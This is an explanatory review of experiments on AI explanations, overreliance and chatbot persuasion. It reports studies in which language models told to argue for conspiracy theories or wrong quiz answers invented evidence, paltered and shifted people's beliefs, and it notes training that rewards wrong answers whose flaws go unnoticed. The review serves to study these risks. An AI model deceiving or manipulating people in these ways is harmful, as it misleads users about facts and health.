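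The difference of 0.06 between 4.53 and 4.59 was not statistically significant (p = 0.253), but the study could have missed a small difference in how much people trusted the two kinds of answer. The p-value implies a standard error of about 0.05, so the true difference probably lies between −0.04 and 0.16, which is tiny on a seven-point scale. The uncertainty may be somewhat greater, because this calculation treats every rating as independent although each person gave 40.

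It is less clear that the explanations caused this. Participants chose what to credit after seeing each answer, and they could credit their own knowledge only if they had some, so the first row of the table probably contains the questions they knew least about. People who have no idea which answer is right will trust right and wrong answers about equally, even without explanations. Fan and colleagues could not test whether the explanations raised trust in the wrong answers because their study, unlike Danry's, had no group that saw the answers alone.

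The ratings are also self-reports of trust, and an average of about 4.5 out of 7 is lukewarm. Participants did not have to act on any of the answers, so the study doesn't show how many would have followed the wrong ones. Experiments on whether explanations improve people's decisions have to measure those decisions directly.

Fan and colleagues also tested 126 combinations of reasoning, evidence, tone and layout in the explanations. In nearly every subject, people trusted explanations with citations and statistics more than those without them. A neutral tone generally did better than flattery or sympathy. Fan and colleagues conclude that a misleading explanation works best when it resembles the way an expert communicates.

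The evidence is better for citations than for tone. When Fan and colleagues ranked the combinations by how far trust in wrong answers exceeded trust in correct ones, four of the top ten used citations and none of the bottom ten did. A neutral tone was about as common at the bottom as at the top. Each combination had only about 50 ratings of wrong answers, so chance probably determined much of the ranking.

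The difficulty of the question mattered more than most of these choices. Trust in wrong answers averaged 4.79 on medium questions and 4.73 on hard ones, but was about a point lower on easy ones. On easy questions, people also trusted wrong answers significantly less than correct ones. We would expect this pattern if people catch errors mainly by already knowing something about the subject. It does not show that explanations have more influence on hard questions, because people might also have trusted a wrong answer without an explanation more when they could not judge it themselves.

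## Whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad

Danry and colleagues' experiment showed that reasons add to the harm done by a false verdict. Explanations could still be worth having if they help people with correct advice more than they hurt them with wrong advice. Whether they do depends partly on how often the AI is right. When a question has only two possible answers, anyone who rejects the wrong one ends up with the right one, so

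accuracy = p × reliance on correct advice + (1 − p) × (1 − reliance on wrong advice),

where p is the share of the advice that is correct. The figures below are invented to show how this works.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on correct advice | 85% | 90% |
| Reliance on wrong advice | 60% | 72% |
| Discernment | 25 points | 18 points |
| Overall reliance if 70% of the advice is correct | 77.5% | 84.6% |
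| Accuracy if 70% of the advice is correct | 71.5% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy if 90% of the advice is correct | 80.5% | 83.8% |

When 70% of the advice is correct, explanations raise people's reliance on it by seven percentage points but don't change their accuracy. Reliance on wrong advice rises more than twice as much as reliance on correct advice, but wrong advice is less than half as common, so the added mistakes cancel out the added correct answers.

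When 90% of the advice is correct, the same change in behaviour raises people's accuracy by about three percentage points, even though they have become worse at telling good advice from bad. They would do even better by copying all of the advice. A rise in accuracy therefore doesn't show that explanations improved anyone's judgement.

Overall reliance, or how often people follow advice, is an even poorer measure of whether they can tell good advice from bad. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) points out that the same level of reliance can go with a wide range of accuracy. For example, someone who follows 84.6% of advice that is 70% correct could score 85.4% if all the advice she rejects is wrong, or 54.6% if all of it is right.

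### When the AI is better than its users

Early research on explainable AI often reported that explanations improved people's decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) examined eight such studies, and in every one the AI alone did better than the people it helped. In one study, people identifying fake hotel reviews were 51.1% accurate alone and 74.6% accurate with the AI's help, while the AI alone was 87.0% accurate. Explanations that only made people follow the AI more often, whether or not it was right, would have produced the same improvement.

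Bansal and colleagues chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Some of their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and others answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. In each task, some people saw only the AI's recommendation and how confident it was, while others also saw an explanation. For most of the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For the LSAT, a researcher wrote a sentence or two in support of each answer.

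People working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not improve their accuracy further. On beer reviews, people were 89% accurate when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score, and 88% accurate when the AI also highlighted the words behind its recommendation. For beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

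Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw its explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most of these mistakes were easy for a person to spot, and participants learned after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people who had watched the AI make obvious mistakes relied on it less.

### Written explanations do not fix this

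Highlighted words are a crude kind of explanation, so a written paragraph might do better. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that adding explanations based on features or rules to an AI's prediction often doesn't improve decisions further. But they also cite an experiment on mushroom picking, run at a public art festival, in which explanations did help.

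Marusich and colleagues asked 320 people either to judge whether someone earned more than a certain amount or to predict whether a student would pass a course. Participants saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. They saw the prediction alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. That made eight groups of 40 people. Each person made 20 judgements and learned after each one whether it was correct.

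The researchers predicted that more persuasive explanations would raise reliance and lower accuracy. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions (p = 0.44). Reliance differed (p = 0.03), but only the neutral explanation raised it significantly above its level when people saw a prediction with no explanation. The extremely persuasive explanations contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put people off.

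The experiment could have missed a small change in accuracy. With 80 people per condition, the difference in accuracy between two conditions has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. If an explanation raised reliance on both correct and wrong advice by five points, and 70% of the advice was correct, accuracy would rise by only two points.

When Marusich and colleagues looked at correct and wrong predictions separately, explanations seemed to raise reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones, so people may have become worse at telling the two apart. But this analysis was exploratory, and they report no statistical test of the difference. Of the people who saw only the predictions, 30% outscored the AI, compared with 31% of those given neutral explanations and about 23% of those given either kind of persuasive explanation, but these differences were not significant.

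*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It measured "appropriate reliance", meaning that people follow correct advice and override wrong advice. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the system gave a single combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it broke its advice into parts. They did not measurably reduce how often people overrode wrong advice. But their effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ significantly between correct and wrong advice (p = 0.387), so there was no evidence that they helped people tell the two apart.

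### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

Even when people don't act on an explanation, it may leave them with too much faith in the answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answers were correct. The answers were to multiple-choice exam questions and trivia questions. In the first set of experiments, each answer came with the model's ordinary explanation.

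The researchers measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones by calculating how often a randomly chosen correct answer would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Participants scored about 59% or 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The probabilities that the language models assigned to their own answers, which participants could not see, scored between 75% and 78%. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that their explanations did not convey.

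On the multiple-choice questions, participants also thought the language models were more accurate than they were. The explanations may not be the only cause. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover a wide range of confidence levels, and the two language models got only 55% and 50% of them right. Participants could not know that the questions were probably harder than usual for the AI.

A second set of experiments varied the length of the explanations. Long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the language model, and short ones had 24 to 34. A third kind gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident in those with long ones. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 54% with long explanations and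 57% with no reasons.

Even when people were right to doubt an answer, they did not always choose a better one. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also gave their own answers, which matched the language model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, the model had been right only 39% of the time, compared with about half overall. People had evidently spotted some of its weaker answers, but the answers they chose instead were right only 33% of the time. With more than two options, a person who correctly rejects one answer still has to find the right one.

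Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, found that confidence rose within single decisions while accuracy did not. They gave 27 students puzzles showing a grid of shapes with one panel missing. The students had to work out the pattern and pick the right panel from eight. Each student answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, and could change their answer each time.

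| | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved students' accuracy but not their confidence, while the explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy. The explanation was either a paragraph written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap showing which parts of the images affected another AI's answer. The table combines the results for both kinds. With so few students, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of the explanation on accuracy.

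### Shape puzzles and law school questions

Cohen and colleagues also compared explanations with other kinds of help. They split 100 students into five groups of 20 and gave each student ten shape puzzles. One group worked alone, and the other four received AI answers, six of them right and four wrong. Students who saw a written explanation followed 84.2% of the correct answers but corrected only 16.2% of the wrong ones. Those who saw the probability the AI gave to each option followed fewer correct answers (75.8%) but corrected more of the wrong ones (37.5%).

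Cohen and colleagues drew a firmer conclusion from this result in the first version of their paper (April 2026) than in the August 2026 revision. In the revision, they report that the differences in correcting errors across the four AI groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), and they conclude that no additional help significantly improved accuracy beyond the AI's answer alone.

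The percentages amount to 13 corrections out of 80 with explanations and 30 out of 80 with probabilities. The gap is large, but these were the lowest and highest of four groups, which would differ somewhat by chance alone. Also, Claude 3.7 Sonnet provided the answers with written explanations, while a program trained on these puzzles provided those with probabilities, and the program's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

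Explanations worked much better in a third study, where 80 students each answered ten LSAT questions. All the AI answers came from ChatGPT-5, and again six were right and four were wrong.

| What students saw with the AI's answer | Followed correct answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
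| ChatGPT's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students with ChatGPT's explanations followed more of its correct answers and also corrected more of its wrong ones. Their accuracy was significantly higher than every other group's, and they were the only group to beat ChatGPT's own accuracy of 60%, so they were not just copying it. The evidence on correcting errors is a little less clear, because the revision gives the same test statistic for that measure as for accuracy, probably by mistake. These students still left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected.

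Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations helped more with the LSAT questions because these were also in words. A sentence can point directly to the flaw in an argument, but a reader has to translate a sentence about shapes back into a picture. Probabilities were also less useful for these questions because ChatGPT often gave very high ones to wrong answers. But the puzzle and LSAT studies used different tasks, AI systems and explanations, so comparing them can't show which of these differences mattered.

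### A chatbot's reasons or the sources themselves

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared reading a chatbot's explanation with going to the sources as ways to check a fact. In the study, 80 people each judged whether 20 claims were true or false. Other people had used Wikipedia to write the claims and had made them hard to check. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

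People judged 74% of claims correctly when they read ChatGPT's explanations, 73% when they read passages from Wikipedia, and 59% when they saw only the claims. On these figures, the explanations look like the better tool, since people took about one minute per claim with them and two and a half with the passages.

The results look different when ChatGPT's right and wrong verdicts are separated. Every claim was either true or false, so Si and colleagues' accuracy figures also show how often people's answers matched ChatGPT's verdict, even in groups that never saw that verdict.

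| What people saw | Matched ChatGPT when it was right | Matched ChatGPT when it was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 51% | 10 points |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 65% | 22 points |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 46% | 33 points |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 44% | 29 points |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 57% | 30 points |

People with the explanations were better at telling ChatGPT's right verdicts from its wrong ones than people with no help, but worse than people with any other kind of help. When ChatGPT was wrong, people with the explanations were right 35% of the time, compared with 54% for those who read the passages. Each group had only 16 people, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance. No group saw ChatGPT's verdict without its reasons, so we can't tell from the table how much the reasons added.

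Seeing arguments for both sides reduced overreliance, but people also lost some of the benefit of ChatGPT being right. They had to decide which argument was better, and ChatGPT could often argue well for the wrong side. For example, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins. ChatGPT supported the claim by repeating that he ranked third, and opposed it by correctly stating that he ranked fifth. Readers couldn't tell from the two arguments which number was right.

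When people who had only ChatGPT's explanation rejected its wrong verdict, the most common reason, in 40.7% of cases, was that they noticed ChatGPT contradicting itself. For example, ChatGPT called false the true claim that the American politician Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then wrote that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. Readers could notice this contradiction without knowing anything about Hughes. More capable language models probably contradict themselves less often, so their remaining mistakes may be harder to catch this way.

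### When checking is easier than solving

An explanation is most useful when it makes an answer easy to check. Suppose an AI system says that a large maze has its exit on the left and draws the route. People can follow the line and see whether it goes through a wall, which takes much less effort than solving the maze themselves. Checking the route this way can confirm a correct answer as well as expose a wrong one, so the explanation should help people reject wrong answers without also rejecting correct ones.

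Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, developed this idea into a theory of when people check an AI's answer. In their account, a person can solve the problem alone, check the AI's answer or accept it without checking. Accepting it takes no effort but risks a mistake. People weigh that risk against the effort of the other two options, though not necessarily consciously.

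As a simplified example, suppose a participant earns 10 cents for a correct answer and thinks the AI is wrong 30% of the time. A check that catches and corrects every error would gain her 3 cents on average, so it is worth doing only if she would make the effort for less than that. If she thinks the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the check would gain her only half a cent. Accepting the answer without checking it may then be sensible, even if it looks careless to the researcher who planted the errors.

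Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that earlier experiments found little benefit from explanations because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, reading an explanation of a reading-comprehension answer can take as much work as reading the passage. They predicted that explanations would reduce overreliance more when the task was harder or the explanation was easier to check.

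In five studies, a total of 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. As in earlier research, explanations made no difference to how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers on easy mazes. On harder mazes, explanations made people accept wrong answers less often, and explanations that were easier to understand had a larger effect. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer paid more. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand or came with harder tasks.

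These studies make a good case that explanations can help, but a maze is an especially favourable example because everything needed to check the answer is on the screen, and a route through a wall is plainly wrong. The income judgements in Marusich's experiment couldn't be checked this way. An explanation could give reasons why a married graduate probably earns a high salary, but reading it carefully wouldn't reveal what that particular person earned. An explanation of a historical fact falls in between, because readers can check it, but only by finding a source.

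The theory also fits Cohen's results fairly well, since a student can check an explanation of an LSAT answer against the text of the question. But Bansal and colleagues also used LSAT questions, and their explanations did not improve accuracy more than showing the AI's confidence did. This may be because their researcher wrote a logical supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones, in the same concise style. Cohen and colleagues reused those explanations for their expert group, which corrected fewer errors than the group that read ChatGPT's own explanations.

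If that is the reason, explanations help people tell good advice from bad only if they are easy to read and check, and if the reasons given for wrong answers look worse on inspection than the reasons given for correct ones. The training that Wen and colleagues studied works against the second condition, because it rewards a language model for wrong answers whose flaws people fail to notice.

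## Persuasion in conversation, true and false

Someone who doubts a chatbot's explanation can say what they find unconvincing, and the chatbot can then answer that objection and offer more evidence. A single written explanation can address only the objections anticipated when it was written.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who thought there was a 49% chance that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The researchers had instructed GPT-4o to argue for the theory. It endorsed the participant's suspicions and made up evidence for them, and the participant's estimate rose to 99%. In a second conversation, GPT-4o rebutted the false claims, explaining for example that the trails are ordinary contrails, and the estimate fell to 10%. Few participants'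 estimates changed nearly as much.

It is less clear how much of the effect comes from the back-and-forth. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, asked British adults to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved their agreement by 6.1 points compared with a control group, while a conversation with GPT-4o moved it by about 9. With GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 10.5. Conversation was therefore about 50% more persuasive than a written message.

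Argyle, Busby and colleagues found no such advantage in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), which reports two American experiments with about 1,800 people each. GPT-4 argued against people's views on immigration or on teachers' politics in the classroom, using either a single message or a six-turn conversation. Every version moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and the conversations were not clearly more persuasive than the single messages.

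The two results may not conflict. If conversation made GPT-4 50% more persuasive, the gain in Argyle's experiments would have been only one or two points, and those experiments were designed to detect differences of two points or more. Argyle and colleagues also checked that the arguments had similar content in every version, whereas Hackenburg's conversations averaged seven turns and had room for much more material than a 200-word message. Conversation may persuade partly because it lets the system say more.

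### Arguing for and against the same theories

Costello and colleagues ran four experiments with a total of 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who gave a rating between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned them to a language model that argued for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

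The conversations were short and one-sided. Participants wrote about 120 words on average, while the language models wrote between 820 and 2,580, depending on the experiment. Except where the table shows otherwise, the instructions allowed the language models to invent evidence.

| Language model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
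|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

Arguing for the truth did not make the language models consistently more persuasive. In the first two experiments, the model was about as persuasive when arguing for a conspiracy theory as when arguing against it. With the safeguards removed, the difference was 1.5 points in favour of the conspiracy theory (95% confidence interval −1.0 to 4.0). In the fourth experiment, Claude and Grok raised belief somewhat more than they lowered it, and Gemini did the reverse.

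The standardised effect sizes (Hedges' g) in the first two experiments were between 1.03 and 1.19, which psychologists would normally call very large. But g divides the change by the spread of the starting ratings, and the researchers had narrowed that spread by excluding everyone who started below 25 or above 75, so the changes in points better show how far people moved. None of the experiments had a control group without persuasion, because earlier studies of this kind had found almost no change in people who talked to an AI about something else.

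Making more false claims did not clearly make a model more persuasive. Of the three models, Gemini made the largest share of false claims and Claude the smallest, but Gemini raised belief less than Claude did. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Arguing for the truth was more effective in some respects. With the safeguards removed, GPT-4o lowered belief by at least 40 points in 16% of people, but raised it by that much in only 7%. The average participant started at 55, so belief had slightly more room to fall than to rise, which may explain part of the difference.

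In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to post it. Arguments against the theory cut the proportion of people willing to post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. Arguments for the theory raised that proportion by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, but none of the increases was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, although nobody in the experiment posted anything.

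### Trust and correction

Being misled did not make participants trust AI less. In the first experiment, trust in generative AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people who heard arguments for the conspiracy theory, and by 0.37 among those who heard arguments against it. The difference was small (g = 0.09, p = 0.028), and an equally small difference in the second experiment was not quite significant (p = 0.078). According to one sentence in the paper, people who heard arguments against the theory gave the higher ratings across all four experiments combined. This contradicts the abstract and may be an error.

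People also rated the misleading arguments as stronger (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84) and said they had learned more from them. They found the language model more collaborative too, probably because its arguments supported a theory they half believed. Their ratings would have been a poor way to identify which conversations had misled them.

Everyone who had heard arguments for a theory then received a correction. They read a notice that the AI might have used false information, and GPT-4o, given the whole earlier conversation, rebutted each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, ending 5.8 and 3.2 points below where it had started.

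Costello and colleagues conclude that the corrections more than undid the damage, and people did end up believing the theory less than they had originally. But people who heard only arguments against the theory ended 12.1 and 12.9 points below their starting point, so those who were misled first still believed it more. The comparison isn't clean, because the correction targeted particular claims and not the whole theory. The correction also came immediately and from a system that had access to exactly what the person had been told, advantages that someone misled by a chatbot at home is unlikely to have.

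### An instruction to be accurate

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The instruction cut the rise in belief from 11.9 points to 4.6 (g = 0.38), while arguments against the theories worked about as well as before (g = 0.92).

The instruction worked in two ways. In 14.8% of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to argue for the theory, it failed to do so and often ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in those conversations. When GPT-4o did argue for the theory, it was only 64% as persuasive as it was without the instruction. On these figures, weaker arguments account for somewhat more than half of the total reduction in persuasion and switching sides accounts for the rest, although Costello and colleagues attribute most of the reduction to switching sides.

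The comparison is less secure than one within a single experiment, because Costello and colleagues recruited the participants for the third experiment separately, and those participants were about 11 years younger on average than the ones in the second. The researchers also did not preregister the third experiment separately, and they treat its results as exploratory.

The instruction also left a language model free to defend a false theory with true statements, by choosing suggestive ones and leaving out the context. Psychologists call this paltering. In the most accurate quarter of conversations arguing for a theory, belief in it still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. Someone who checked every claim in such a conversation would find few errors, as with the story about quinine and fever.

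GPT-5.2, the fourth language model in the last experiment, tried to argue for the theory in only 21.4% of conversations, although the prompt told it to and let it invent evidence. The other three leading models tested, Claude, Grok and Gemini, followed the instruction in 88% to 97%. GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of its conversations and openly refused in 15.6%. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, and belief fell by 14.0 points on average among the people it was supposed to persuade. A capable language model can evidently resist this kind of misuse.

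Costello and colleagues told the language models which side to take, so these figures measure what happens when somebody wants a chatbot to mislead. They don't show how often chatbots promote conspiracy theories to people who simply ask about them.

### More claims, less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues studied what makes a conversation persuasive by randomly assigning 76,977 people to conversations with 19 language models about 707 political positions. They counted 466,769 fact-checkable claims. Another language model rated the claims for accuracy, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

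| What changed | Gain in persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the original training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, probably the same size | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most promising of at least 12 replies, open models | 2.3 |
| The same method, leading commercial models | 0.6 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the listener | 0.4 |

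Larger language models were more persuasive, but the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o differed in persuasiveness by more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The two versions were thought to be the same size, so the difference probably came from how OpenAI trained the newer one after its initial training.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried two kinds of persuasion training. Training language models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations had almost no effect. The second method worked much better. They trained a separate program to predict how much each possible reply would persuade the listener, and the chatbot sent the reply with the highest score. They report that this raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small, freely available language model, from about 6 points to 9, enough to match the older GPT-4o. An organisation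 without a large computing budget could therefore have a highly persuasive chatbot.

Among eight styles of argument, the prompt to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Appealing to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction, as did deep canvassing, in which door-to-door campaigners try to draw out people's own experiences. Across the eight styles, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the researchers randomly assigned the prompts and the training, not the number of claims, so something else that rose with the number of claims could explain some of the added persuasion.

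Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. When the newer GPT-4o used the facts-and-evidence prompt, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 56% and 70% in one experiment and 72% and 82% in another. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a system combining the most persuasive settings would shift people's views by 15.9 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

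Falsehoods do not appear to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a language model to make up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test because the increase was so small. Across all the conditions, however, false claims also added no persuasive effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. In *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK's AI Security Institute, which took part in the study, suggests that false claims appear because a system that keeps producing claims eventually runs out of reliable facts and turns to weaker ones.

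If that explanation is right, a chatbot could mislead people without anyone wanting it to lie. A campaign might ask only for as much evidence as possible, and some of that evidence would be false. Finding the false claims unpersuasive in themselves would do little to protect listeners, because they seem to be impressed by the quantity of evidence.

### Against paid and practised humans

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared human persuaders with AI systems on ten British policy questions. The humans fell into three groups, which were ordinary online workers, top finishers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions they would argue for and spent an average of eight paid hours on research. The best performers in the last two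 groups could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points they moved people | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 leading performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that showed how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the listener and what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they used 54% more checkable claims, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

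Shortening and slowing the AI's replies made much more difference. Debaters had written 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds, while the AI had written 294 words and begun almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to about 51 words and 92 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). This supports the idea that the amount of material matters, and does so more directly than the earlier counts of claims. But the researchers changed both the length of the replies and the wait, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

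The AI's advantage in producing text may matter less in speech, where people don't have to type. But the advantage extended to behaviour in the same series of experiments, where AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

AI's advantage is less clear in *This House Debates AI*, where an older language model, Llama 3.1 405B, won 51.2% of 100 written debates against 20 experienced debaters. Five outside raters decided each winner by judging who argued better, which is different from changing their own minds. Experienced debaters may do relatively better on this measure because they are used to impressing judges.

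Testing whether people resist false arguments better than true ones requires questions with known answers, which policy questions lack. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used quiz questions with two possible answers. Schoenegger led an earlier version of the study. For each question, the persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was randomly told to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers followed their advice. Quiz takers did not know whether the persuader was human.

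| Persuader | Followed when arguing for the right answer | Followed when arguing for the wrong answer | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% | 43 points |
| Paid humans | 85.1% | 35.4% | 50 points |

Claude was more persuasive than human persuaders whether it argued for the right answer or the wrong one, but its advantage was three times as large when it argued for the wrong one. People were therefore worse at telling good advice from bad when it came from Claude.

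People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of answers right. Accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher among those Claude tried to help and 15.1 points lower among those it tried to mislead. But as in Danry's experiment, most unaided answers were already right, so accuracy could fall further than it could rise. Claude's help achieved 41% of the possible gain, and its deception 22% of the possible loss. Truthful persuasion had an advantage here that it lacked in Costello's study of conspiracy theories, because quiz takers often knew something about the answer, while Costello had chosen people who were unsure.

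Quiz takers also became harder for Claude to persuade. Its lead over the human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point per question. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. After people had stayed at least 80% confident in a correct answer that Claude argued against, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. There was no such drop with human persuaders. When people know enough to catch a chatbot in an error, catching it seems to make them warier of the chatbot, which fits what Bansal and colleagues saw with book reviews.

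Liu and colleagues repeated the quiz with another language model, DeepSeek v3, and some new questions. They compared its results with the human results from the earlier experiment, and DeepSeek was significantly more persuasive only when arguing for wrong answers. So not every language model has Claude's advantage, even over ordinary paid volunteers.

The reason for Claude's advantage is uncertain. Its messages averaged 70 words, compared with 14 for the humans, which fits Hackenburg's results. But when Liu and colleagues considered several features of the messages together, length no longer clearly predicted whether people followed the advice, while words expressing complete certainty, such as "totally", still did. The researchers counted these words without looking at how the persuaders used them.

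### A friendly manner

People may also believe a chatbot because it talks like a person. Liao and Sundar (2026) tested this with false health information in *Chat but Verify*. They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant, according to McVerry (2026) in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. Each person sent the assistant one question from a list and got a false answer, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the false answers more credible when the assistant's style was more conversational.

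Each participant sent only one question, so the assistant could not learn their reasons or answer objections. The difference must have come from its manner alone. This influence is separate from that of the large volume of evidence in Hackenburg's experiments, and a chatbot could easily combine the two.

Liao and Sundar also varied how people could check the answer. Some saw a small warning icon, some could click a button to check the information, some had to click it before continuing, and some had none of these. The icon alone did not reduce trust, and only people who clicked the button became more sceptical. Nearly half of those given the choice clicked, but they may have been more doubtful to begin with, so the drop in their trust can't all be attributed to checking. All the answers were false, so the experiment could show that checking made people more sceptical but not that it made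 them better at telling true answers from false ones. McVerry reports the direction of the effects but not their size.

### What a persuader gains from knowing the listener

If many audiences are like Schwartzstein and Sunderam's Pat and Oscar, a chatbot will probably persuade more people by adapting its story to each audience.

Salvi and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in online debates between two people or between a person and GPT-4. Some debaters, human and AI, received basic details about their opponents, including their age, sex, ethnicity, job and political affiliation (Bailey, *Chatbots Win the Debate*, 2025). Salvi and colleagues reported that GPT-4 was more persuasive when it had these details.

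Larger studies have found little or no gain from personalization. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave language models personal information through the prompt and through two kinds of training. On average this added 0.43 points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, and none of the three methods added more than one point. Argyle and colleagues compared a generic message with one written for the reader using information from the start of the survey, and found no clear difference. Personal details probably help a little, with a best estimate of about a twentieth of the total effect.

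This doesn't refute the theory, because a persuader in the theory doesn't need most of these details. The broker had to know Pat's and Oscar's prior beliefs and default interpretations, and she could have inferred very little about either from their ages and political parties. Two people of the same age, sex and party can easily know different facts about immigration, or interpret the same crime figure differently.

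One of Hackenburg's methods came closer by including the person's initial opinion and their written explanation of it in the prompt, but even this added less than a point. That is some evidence against large gains from tailoring. But people explain their views during a conversation anyway, so the language models without this information could have learned much of it from the person's first replies. The comparison measures the gain from knowing the listener's reasons in advance, which may be much smaller than the gain from knowing them at all.

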